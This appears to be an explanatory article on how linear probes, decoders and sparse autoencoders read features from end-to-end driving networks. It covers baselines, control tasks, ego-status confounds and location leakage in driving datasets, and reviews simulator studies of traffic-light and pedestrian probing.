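# Linear probes and latent decoders for end-to-end driving networks

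## What is read from a driving network, and how?

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained network that takes in observations of the road and outputs a driving plan, or the steering, throttle and brake commands themselves. The idea goes back to 1988, when a small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. In the classical modular approach, one program detects vehicles, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. Each passes the next a result that an engineer can inspect, such as a list of boxes around cars. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or control action. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the plan back through every step and adjust all the steps together.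 The drawback is that the parts no longer have to exchange results an engineer can inspect. They exchange features, which are vectors of numbers that training has shaped and nobody has labelled.

Probes and decoders are models, mostly small ones, that turn these features into things people recognise, such as the position of a nearby vehicle, the state of a traffic light, or a map of the scene from above. They often succeed, but this does not show whether the policy, the part of the network that chooses the action or trajectory, uses the recovered information.

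### From camera to plan

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) builds on TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction), a fairly simple driving network. A standard image network converts the front-camera picture into image features. A second, smaller network encodes the car's speed, the navigation command and the location of the goal. TCP combines the two sets of features, and a recurrent layer uses them to compute waypoints, the positions the car should reach at the next few time steps. Two conventional controllers turn the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. A parallel branch predicts the controls directly. The final command is a weighted mix of both branches' outputs, with more weight on the direct branch in turns.

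UniAD, built for six-camera recordings and described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023), has much more internal structure. It first merges the camera views into a bird's-eye-view grid, a feature map laid out over the ground around the car. The paper's supplement gives the grid's size as 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers in each, or a little over ten million numbers for one moment of driving. UniAD also uses queries, vectors of 256 numbers that gather information from the grid. It starts with 900 object queries, each of which can come to represent one vehicle or pedestrian, and has 300 more for lanes, dividers and crossings. Another query represents the driven car. The planner combines this query with a command (left, right or straight on), uses the result to gather information from the grid again, and outputs six waypoints.

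A probe or decoder can be attached at several places in a driving network. Image features follow the layout of the picture, the bird's-eye-view grid follows the layout of the ground, and each object query represents one road user. Some networks, such as the world model MILE, compress the whole scene into a single latent vector with no spatial layout. A world model is a network that predicts how its own latent state will change given the actions taken. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists occupancy fields and language tokens for current systems. Some driving policies take structured data as input instead of pixels. Those that Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained on Waymo recordings in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* receive the driven car's state, up to 127 surrounding vehicles and the map, so they don't have to interpret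 images but must still choose how to respond to the other cars.

Most of these networks learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the most common form, training reduces the average difference between the network's action and the action an expert driver took in the same recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the network instead learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and training favours actions that lead to more reward.

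There are also two main kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the network's plan with what a human driver did in a recording, without using the plan to move the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, so small errors can grow and the policy has to recover from them. Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop scores cannot measure this recovery and may reward shortcuts that rely on ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and route command). Closed-loop scores also miss some weaknesses. Jeon and colleagues point out that a crude rule such as "find the vehicle in front and follow it at a safe distance" works on most scenes but fails on the rare ones where it is dangerous. Two policies can get the same score for different reasons, which is the practical reason to examine their features.

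### The linear probe

The simplest reader is the linear probe:

prediction = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the vector of features at one chosen point in the driving network, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a short list of offsets. The features are frozen, meaning that the driving network computes them as it would without the probe, and only *W* and *b* change during the probe's training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which can be placed at many points in a system without altering it.

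To test whether a driving network's features show if the light ahead is red, an engineer first collects frames for which the answer is known. A simulator can label its frames automatically, but people have to label real recordings. The engineer then runs the driving network on every frame and stores *h*. If *h* has 512 numbers, *W* has two rows of 512 weights, one for red and one for not red, and *b* has two entries, which makes 1,026 trainable numbers in all. The score for each class is the sum of the features multiplied by that row's weights, plus the class's offset. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2 for red and 0 for not red give red a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to raise the probability of the correct label. This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get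 stuck in a poor local solution. Finally, the engineer measures accuracy on drives not used in training. If it beats a stated baseline, the state of the light is *decodable* from those features by a linear reader.

With two classes, only the difference between the two rows of *W* matters, and that difference is a direction in feature space. The probe measures how far *h* lies along this direction and classifies the input as "red" if the value exceeds a threshold. For a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, the probe is an ordinary linear regression without the softmax. Positions can also be treated as classes. Jeon and colleagues divide the driven car's field of view into an 8 by 8 grid and train a probe to predict which of the 64 cells a vehicle will occupy some seconds later.

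Large feature maps are hard to probe because the probe needs so many weights. A two-class probe on the whole of UniAD's grid would need about 20 million, enough to fit chance patterns in the training frames. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with the early layers of an image classifier, and suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the features or pooling each channel over the image. Pooling UniAD's grid would leave a manageable 256 numbers, but it would also discard the location information that a probe would mostly rely on to identify a traffic light on the wrong side of a junction.

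*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives the usual reason for using a weak probe, which is that a larger one may learn the task itself, so that a high score reflects the probe's ability more than the features. For example, a big enough network trained on raw camera images will learn to detect red lights, but its success is no evidence that they were already detected in its input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, cites an opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the features hold. I think both sides are right, because a powerful probe is the better test of whether the information is present, while a weak one is the better test of whether it is easy to extract.

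A decoder is a larger and more powerful network than a linear probe. It turns features into a structured output, such as an image or a bird's-eye-view semantic map in which each cell has a class like road, vehicle or red light. This output is much easier to understand than a column of accuracies, but it also depends more on what the decoder itself has learned. A decoder trained on thousands of junctions can fill in a plausible kerb from how junctions usually look rather than from the features.

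### Attached afterwards, trained along, or built in

Papers on driving show decoded maps and boxes from three quite different arrangements, and the pictures look much alike.

Researchers train a probe on the frozen features of a driving network that has already been trained. Removing the probe doesn't change how the car drives. Whatever the probe recovers got into the features through the network's original training, so an accurate reading can reveal something about what the network learned.

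An auxiliary decoder can also be trained together with the driving network. The total loss is then roughly the driving loss plus a weighted decoding loss, so the decoding loss also shapes the network's features. Developers do this because an image network learns slowly from a plan, which supplies only a handful of waypoints per frame, and learns much more from a label for every pixel. Chen and colleagues list semantic segmentation and depth estimation as common choices. Accurate decoding is less surprising here, since the network was trained to encode the information, and it still does not show that the plan depends on that information. Chen and colleagues observe that most methods of this type treat the decoded outputs as auxiliary tasks with no explicit impact on the final driving decision, and that a few use them only for an additional safety check.

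In the remaining arrangement, the intermediate output is an input to planning. UniAD is the standard example. One of its modules predicts which cells of the ground other road users will soon occupy. After the planner produces waypoints, an optimiser shifts them to minimise the sum of two terms, one that grows with distance from the original plan and one that grows as a waypoint nears an occupied cell. In the test by Hu and colleagues, this step cut the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.13% at one second and from 1.39% to 1.05% at three seconds, but moved the plans slightly further from the human driver's path. Because the optimiser shifts waypoints in response to occupied cells by design, no probe is needed to find out whether UniAD uses its occupancy map.

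In a rare side-by-side comparison, the same paper reports an average collision rate of 0.77% when planning was the network's only task, 0.94% when separate heads handled all the tasks on shared features, and 0.43% when the tasks fed into one another and the planner. This is weak evidence because it comes from one architecture in an open-loop test, but it suggests that training a network to output a scene description does not by itself ensure that its planner benefits from one.

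UniAD also shows that a single network can mix the arrangements. Its planner works from the car's own query, the bird's-eye-view grid and the occupancy map, and does not take the tracked boxes as a direct input. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the tracker missed an object but the plan was still reasonable. The planner may have picked up the object from the grid, or the object may have made no difference to the plan; it is impossible to tell which from the pictures. UniAD's tasks do not include the state of traffic lights, so reading that from the network would require training a probe.

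Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between auxiliary supervision, which exists only during training, and auxiliary interfaces, which remain visible while the car drives. They ask authors to report which they use. The request is sensible, but visibility doesn't show that an output affects the driving, since a dashboard map can be live and accurate but unconnected to the steering.

Unlike the readers above, a sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor a list of things to look for. It is a network trained on frozen features to express each vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. A person then looks at the scenes in which a given direction is active and tries to name it. The direction might correspond to "pedestrian near the kerb", to something no one had thought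 to label, or to something with no name. The method is new in driving; Jeon and colleagues cite Tas and Wagner (2025), who combine it with probing to interpret and control the motion of the driven car. Like a probe fitted after training, a sparse autoencoder leaves the driving network unchanged, so by itself it gives no evidence that the policy depends on what it finds.

### Present, easy to read, used

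"The network knows the light is red" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Saying that a driving network encodes a red light can mean that the information is *present* in its features, which differ between scenes with and without a red light in some way that a decoder could in principle exploit. This is a weak condition, since the camera image itself meets it whenever the light is in view. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later layer can contain more information about the light than the inputs it was computed from.

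Saying that a layer contains information can mean that the information is *easy to read*. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. In their tests on ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, linear probes for the object class were wrong 99% of the time on the raw input and 31% of the time at the last block. The layers could not have added information, but they had rearranged it. A linear probe measures how well a linear model can read the information, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent. A larger probe may still be able to read it, and so may the policy, whose own layers are seldom linear.

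It can also mean that the policy *uses* the information, so that changing it in the features changes what the policy does. A probe's score can't show this, because it only establishes a correlation between the features and the label. Belinkov attributes the problem to the set-up, in which the original network and the probe train in separate steps and the probe's score doesn't involve the original task. To establish use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by editing the features from "red" to "green" during a run and checking whether the plan changes.

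A probe can read information from a network's features that the network may not use to choose its action. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a car waits at a red light. In every frame the light is red, the speed is zero and the expert brakes, so a network trained by imitation can get the action right from the speed alone. A probe on its features might still read "red" correctly throughout. The network could be braking because of the light or because the car is stationary, and these explanations imply different actions only when the light turns green.

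Suppose a car brakes at a red light that can be decoded from its network, but the policy is responding to the car's own speed. The car may then drive through the next red light if it approaches at 50 kilometres an hour, even if that light is also decoded correctly. An engineer who assumed the car braked because of the first light would expect it to brake for the second.

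## When does a high probe score mean anything?

A probe that reads the state of a traffic light with 93% accuracy may have found something important or nothing, depending on how accurate a baseline predictor without access to the network's features would be on the same frames.

When Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, they mostly tested them on the classes the network had learned to recognise, so they could compare a probe's accuracy with that of the finished network. A network that has only learned to output waypoints has no traffic-light accuracy to compare with, so an engineer who probes it for traffic lights has to set up other comparisons.

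### What to compare the score with

A probe should at least beat the majority-class baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) classifies 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, as straight driving, so a probe that always answers "straight" would be right about three times in four without any input.

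A harder baseline to beat is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. Jeon and colleagues subtract its score from the score of the probe on the network's features. The difference shows what the network's processing has made easier to read. This works well for structured input like theirs, but a linear probe on raw camera pixels does so badly at most tasks that features from almost any network beat it, even an untrained one.

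An untrained network of the same shape, with random weights, is the more informative baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and the probes' error was 8% on the pixels and 2% on the random features. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, report a similar effect for ELMo, a language network that computes a vector for each word from the sentence around it. A probe for the relation between two phrases was right 55.8% of the time on ELMo's context-free word vectors, 69.1% of the time after layers with random weights, and 75.2% after the trained layers. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore required no training of those layers. Random layers can still mix information from neighbouring words, and an untrained driving network similarly mixes neighbouring pixels and often successive frames.

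In driving, the most important comparison is with ego status alone. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command, with no camera. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. Two camera-based networks, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres when their planners also received ego status, and 1.25 and 1.03 metres when they had no ego status at all. Ego-MLP's plans hit the kerb more often than UniAD's (2.93% against 1.59%), so the cameras contribute something that the usual measures don't capture. But when Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its perception broke down completely and its plans barely changed. Setting the speed input to 100 metres per second, however, produced wildly impractical trajectories.

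Ego status can also enter the features in ways that a network diagram doesn't make obvious. The official version of UniAD doesn't feed it to the planner but does use it to build the bird's-eye-view grid, and this alone cut the planning error from 1.03 to 0.66 metres. A probe on that grid may therefore be able to recover the car's speed, so anything correlated with speed, such as a red light, may also look decodable.

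### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined a different explanation for a high score, that the probe had learned the task by itself. They probed ELMo for parts of speech. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. English grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

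*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so it mainly helped the probe memorise. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

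The control works only if the random labels belong to something that recurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. But if every camera frame got its own coin toss, no probe could reliably beat 50% on new frames, however good it was at memorising. In driving, the closest equivalent to a recurring word is probably a place. An engineer could toss one coin per junction and label all frames from that junction with the result. A probe that predicts these labels on later visits must be recognising junctions, so it could also learn which junctions usually have a red light.

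Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, add the condition that the control must be at least as easy as the real task. If it is harder, the probe will score higher on the real task even when the network has learned nothing relevant. They work with a toy language whose programs steer a robot around a grid, and probe a language model for the states the robot passes through. As a control, they give the commands a different set of meanings. Random labels for several hundred junctions may well fail their condition, because two colours are easier to learn than several hundred arbitrary facts. In a simulator, a fairer control might be a shop sign, as large and bright as the traffic light, that switches colour at random. If a probe decodes the sign's colour as accurately as the light's, learning to drive has not made the light any easier to decode than other coloured objects.

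### Red light, or standing still?

A random-label control does not show whether a probe for traffic-light colour is relying on the car's speed instead. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 frames from junctions, 500 with a red light and 500 with a green one. The car is stationary in 450 of the red frames and in 50 of the green ones, where it may be waiting for a queue to clear. A probe that used only speed could classify 900 of the 1,000 frames correctly.

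| | Standing still | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 450 | 50 |
| Green light | 50 | 450 |

The rule "red if the car is standing still, otherwise green" gives the correct colour on 900 of the 1,000 frames, so speed alone gives 90% accuracy.

Now suppose a linear probe on the network's features scores 93% and is right on all 900 frames where the speed rule is right. It is then right on only 30 of the 100 conflicting frames, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing, so the engineer has not shown that the probe detects the light. Even those 30 correct answers may come from the car's deceleration, which the features may contain, since a car still moving towards a red light is often braking.

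Another probe could reach the same 93% by being right on 93 of the conflicting frames and 837 of the rest. That would be good evidence that its reading does not depend on speed. Accuracy on the conflicting frames distinguishes the two probes, even though their overall accuracy is the same.

Labelling each junction by coin toss would not expose the probe that reads speed either. Speed does not predict those labels, so if the probe cannot recognise junctions, its control accuracy will be near 50% and its selectivity of about 43 points will look excellent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control that suits the problem better. It studies language models, where the confound is a state's position in a chain of reasoning, because earlier positions succeed more often. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same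 position, so a control probe can exploit only position. All 50 probes in the main text beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The engineer at the junction can control for speed in the same way, by shuffling the "red" and "green" labels separately among frames where the car is stopped and frames where it is moving. A control probe then has an expected accuracy of at most 90%. Against this control, the 93% probe has a selectivity of 3 points out of a possible 10.

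A poor score on the conflicting frames doesn't prove that the light is absent from the features. If the features encode speed clearly and the light only faintly, training on these 1,000 frames will produce a probe that mostly follows speed. To test for the light, the engineer can train a new probe on 50 frames from each cell of the table and discard the other 800. A probe that uses only speed will then score 50%. Anything above that comes from some other source, which could still be deceleration unless the engineer balances that too.

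### How strong should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang could also make larger probes more selective, though their results seem to favor linear ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer examples and penalizing large weights also helped. The usual remedy, dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help consistently.

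Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, base their case for the strongest possible probe on mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after a perfect probe reads the features *R*. The difference is the information the features carry about the label. Any real probe leaves at least as much uncertainty as a perfect one, so its result is a lower bound on that information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's concern no longer applies, because there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the features encoding it.

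Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe can end up measuring the input rather than the network. By the data processing inequality, a network's features can't contain more information than its input. If each input also gets its own distinct feature vector, as they assume for the language model BERT, no information is lost either. For a driving network, a perfect probe would then measure how well camera images determine the state of traffic lights, which depends on the cameras and roads rather than the network. A strong probe is more informative when it fails. A network that shrinks its images at the start may permanently lose information about a distant light, and if even a strong probe with plenty of data can't find the light, that information is probably gone.

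Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, and propose the *gain*, which is the extra information in the features beyond some chosen function of them. For a traffic light, the obvious choice is speed. In the junction example, the uncertainty about the light is 1 bit per frame. Knowing only whether the car is standing still reduces this to a 90:10 guess, or 0.47 bits, so the features can add at most 0.47 bits. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simple context-free word vectors. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most about 12% more about grammatical relations. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory, and they attribute this to probes that had to learn from limited data.

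Some researchers see no reason to penalise probes for memorisation, since people learn much of their language by memorising it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments had pointed to the opposite. Features that identify a word also help a probe look up its random tag, so accuracy on random tags does not measure the probe alone.

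The objection to penalising memorisation is weaker in driving than in language, where remembering that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing English. Remembering that the light at a certain junction was red in the recordings is not part of seeing a traffic light.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that many users of simple probes are interested in ease of access instead, and urge them to define it properly. Voita and Titov had proposed a measure a few weeks earlier. Alice has the features and the labels for every frame, Bob has only the features, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block of labels outright. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length of the code is

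*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | features of block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* the number of classes, and *p*ᵢ the probe after training on the first *i* blocks. A probe that picks up the light from a few dozen frames produces a short code. One that needs nearly all the data first predicts many blocks badly, and each bad prediction costs bits. The code length therefore measures both how accurate the probe becomes and how much data it took to get there.

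On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. In a variant that also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, the figures were 267 and 163. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

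This guards well against memorisation, but not against a probe that infers the light from the car's speed. "Standing still means red" is about the simplest rule a probe could learn, so its code is very short. Sending the 1,000 junction labels takes 1,000 bits without any prediction and about 470 with the speed rule, plus a little for learning the rule. A code from the features is evidence about the light only if it is clearly shorter than the speed rule's code.

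### Traps in driving recordings

A high probe score means little if the test frames nearly duplicate the training frames, as they often do in driving recordings. NuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so a car that waits 30 seconds at a light contributes 60 almost identical frames. A random split that holds out a fifth of the frames puts about 48 of these in training and 12 in the test, and a probe that has memorised the scene gets all 12 right. The duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is. At this rate, 450 frames of standing at red could come from as few as eight waits, so the engineer should calculate the margin of error over waits or whole drives.

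Keeping each drive on one side of the split removes these copies, but cars return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that in the standard nuScenes split, which does keep drives apart, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, another common dataset, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%. The paper examines networks that draw a map of lanes, crossings and road edges from the car's sensors. When these networks were trained and tested in separate places, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100. Much of their apparent skill had been recall of the training map. A probe for lanes or crossings can benefit from the same overlap. Splitting the probe's data by place doesn't fully solve the problem if the driving network trained on the test streets, because its features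 may reflect what it memorised there. The test drives should come from places that were used to train neither the probe nor the network.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a more direct check, which replaces the current camera images with stored memories from earlier passes near the same position. These memories contain roughly what is permanent about the place and nothing about the present traffic. The researchers use this check to audit driving benchmarks, but it would also suit probes. If a probe can predict the state of today's traffic light from features computed from another day's images, it is relying on the place.

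Accuracy is also misleading when a class is rare. Suppose 100 frames out of 10,000 contain a pedestrian, and a probe finds 60 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Its accuracy is 98.7%, which is worse than the 99% for always answering "no pedestrian". Its *recall*, the share of pedestrians it finds, is 60%, and its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 40%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.48 for this probe and zero for always answering "no pedestrian". AUROC can make such a probe look better than it is, because the 90 false alarms are less than 1% of the empty frames even though they are most of the alarms. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the alarm threshold varies, shows the low precision clearly.

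Labels can also cover things the camera cannot see. A simulator can list every nearby vehicle, including those behind a lorry or round a corner. If a probe misses these hidden vehicles, the network's features are not at fault. If it finds them, the network may be retaining information about a car that was in view a second earlier, which would be a real ability, or the probe may have learned that cars usually queue at that spot. Separate scores for objects that are visible, recently visible and never visible would help to distinguish these explanations. Traffic lights raise the same problem, because a car that stops right at the line may have the light above its camera's field of view, and its own lack of motion can then be the best remaining clue to the light's colour.

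### What a sound driving probe reports

Most of the controls need little compute, since they reuse stored features or require one more pass over the frames. The ego-status control should come first, because speed and braking correlate with many of the variables an engineer might want to decode.

| What to report | What could otherwise explain a high score |
|---|---|
| The majority-class score, with F1 or precision and recall for each class | One answer is far more common than the others |
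| The same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network of the same shape | The information was easy to read already, or the architecture alone made it so |
| A reader given only ego status, including recent speed and braking | The label goes along with the car's own motion |
| Accuracy where ego status points to the wrong answer, and a control with labels shuffled among frames of similar ego status | The probe follows ego status and gains a few points elsewhere |
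| A control task with one random label per place | The probe recognises places and memorises their labels |
| Test drives in places new to both the probe and the driving network | Near-identical frames, or remembered streets |
| A linear and a stronger probe side by side, or the code length | The probe learned the task itself |
| Separate scores for visible and hidden objects | The probe has learned where objects usually are |
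| A margin of error over drives | A few long waits supply most of the frames |

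## What can be read about the present scene from frozen features?

A 2020 simulator study provides the most direct measurements of how well labelled probes can read traffic lights and pedestrians from a camera-based driving network. Newer studies control their images much better, but they mostly probe vision-language models, which answer questions about a road scene and do not steer.

### Affordances learned from driving actions

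Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined whether a network trained only to predict driving actions also encodes what those actions respond to. They recorded about 50 hours of the CARLA simulator's autopilot driving in Town01, a small simulated town. Their encoder turned the camera image, the car's speed and the navigation command into 512 features. In the behaviour-cloning version, a small network then predicted the autopilot's steering, throttle and brake from these features, and training used no traffic-light labels.

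The researchers then froze the encoder and fitted linear probes for four *affordances*, quantities that matter for the next action:

- pedestrian hazard: a pedestrian is in the car's lane, less than 10 metres away
- vehicle hazard: a car, van, motorbike or cyclist is in the lane, less than 10 metres away
- red light: a red light that applies to the lane is less than 10 metres away
- relative heading: the angle between the car and its lane

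The probes were trained on 1% of the data, about 36,000 labelled images or half an hour of driving, and tested on an hour of driving in another town, Town02.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues probed an encoder with random weights, one trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and one trained with ST-DIM, which learns to tell whether two frames are consecutive. They also tried two other ways of learning from actions. An inverse model predicts the action that led from one frame to the next, and a forward model also predicts the next frame's features from the current features and the action.

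| Encoder's training | Pedestrian (F1) | Vehicle (F1) | Red light (F1) | Heading error: left turn / straight / right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 11.4° / 1.9° / 24.7° |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 11.7° / 2.8° / 25.6° |
| ST-DIM | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 10.4° / 2.6° / 18.8° |
| Forward model | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 5.4° / 0.5° / 6.6° |
| Inverse model | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 3.6° / 0.5° / 3.8° |
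| Behaviour cloning | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 4.9° / 1.2° / 6.3° |

Learning from actions alone made red lights and the car's heading much easier to read than ImageNet training did. The benefit was smaller for vehicles, which are common in everyday photographs. No encoder did well on pedestrians, and ST-DIM matched behaviour cloning there without using any actions. If precision and recall are about equal, an F1 of 0.47 means the probe misses more than half of the pedestrians in the car's path and more than half of its alarms are false.

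The differences are also less certain than the paper's error bars suggest. The error bars are mostly a point or less on a 100-point scale, but they only show variation across three random seeds for training the probe, not how much the scores would change with another hour of driving or another town.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the actions have to come from a competent driver. They collected 20 hours in which the car acted at random, crashing and driving on the pavement, and compared them with 20 hours of expert driving. With the inverse model, the red-light score was 0.73 after training on expert data and 0.59 after training on random data, and the pedestrian scores were 0.45 and 0.26. The forward model's red-light score fell from 0.58 with expert data to 0.16 with random data, well below that of the untrained encoder.

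The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from expert driving. Some of that benefit may come from the scenes rather than the actions, because a driver who stops at red lights also records a lot of footage of them. ST-DIM ignores actions, yet its red-light score was 0.63 on expert footage and 0.47 on random footage.

### A readable light and a car that doesn't stop

Speed could explain part of the red-light score. It is one of the encoder's inputs, and Xiao and colleagues report no speed-only baseline. Their label also covers only the last 10 metres before a light. A car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under two seconds but may then wait there much longer, so it is probably stationary in most frames labelled red. The untrained encoder has the same speed input but scores only 0.42, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though training may also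 have made speed easier to read. Speed also cannot distinguish a stop at a red light from a stop in a queue of cars.

According to the supplement, a behaviour-cloned network driving the car crossed traffic lights on red 74% of the time in the training town and 63% in the new one. Probes on the behaviour-cloning encoder detected red lights with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.75 in the same towns. The comparison is not exact, because the network that drove was a retrained version of an earlier design called CILRS, and its features may differ somewhat from the ones Xiao and colleagues probed.

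One explanation is that the features encoded the state of the light but the policy made little use of it. Another is that the probe mostly detected when a car was already standing at a light, which does not help a car still approaching one. Separate probe scores for moving and stationary cars would help distinguish these explanations, but Xiao and colleagues do not report any.

The images contained enough information for the car to stop at red lights. When the encoder was fine-tuned on five hours of labelled affordances and its predictions were fed to a simple controller, the car crossed on red only 8% of the time in both towns. The controller was designed to brake whenever the network predicted a red light.

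*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced CILRS, had shown a similar mismatch a year earlier. Its activation maps, which show where in the image a network's features are strongest, were more selective for traffic lights in CILRS than in a smaller network. CILRS also stopped more often, but it still crossed on red 47% of the time.

### Image pairs that differ in one thing

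In ordinary driving, red lights coincide with braking, queues and junctions. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, avoided such correlations by making their own images in CARLA. For example, they rendered the same scene with and without a pedestrian, changing nothing else. A probe that tells these images apart cannot be relying on the car's speed or location.

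The study covers four concepts: whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is, and which way it faces. Each object appears at distances from 5 metres, in most cases, up to 50 metres, with 500 images per answer at each distance. None of the concepts involves traffic lights, and the closest case is a truck with its left or right blinker on.

The researchers probed six small vision-language models, two of which are training variants of the same model. One of the six, DriveFusionQA, had been fine-tuned for driving. In each model, a vision encoder converts image patches into features, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question. The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer on several simulated towns and tested it on a new one. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six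 models at the shortest distance, which is 10 metres for the pedestrian's side of the road and 5 metres for everything else.

| Concept (accuracy from guessing) | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (50%) | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Traffic barrel present (50%) | 94–99% | 100% | 82–100% |
| Number of pedestrians, 0 to 4 (20%) | 61–74% | 82–89% | 76–87% |
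| Number of barrels, 0 to 4 (20%) | 74–95% | 96–98% | 74–91% |
| Which truck blinker is on (50%) | 53–58% | 89–100% | 50–100% |
| Pedestrian's side of the road (50%) | 63–74% | 98–100% | 63–100% |
| Pedestrian's walking direction (50%) | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Bicycle's direction (50%) | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

Small differences in this table mean little because there are only 50 test images per answer. On average, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points below the measured accuracy.

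Probes for whether an object is present perform at chance in the first layers of the vision encoder and nearly perfectly by its middle or late layers, at least for objects up to 20 metres away. Counts become easier to read in the middle of the language model. On a scale where guessing scores zero and perfect accuracy scores 100%, the probe for the number of pedestrians 10 metres away in the model Ovis2.5 rises from 67.6% at layer 12 of the language model to 87.8% at layer 16. The projector mostly has little effect. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5 it makes counts slightly harder to read, but later layers recover the loss. In InternVL3.5 it is also a serious bottleneck for orientation.

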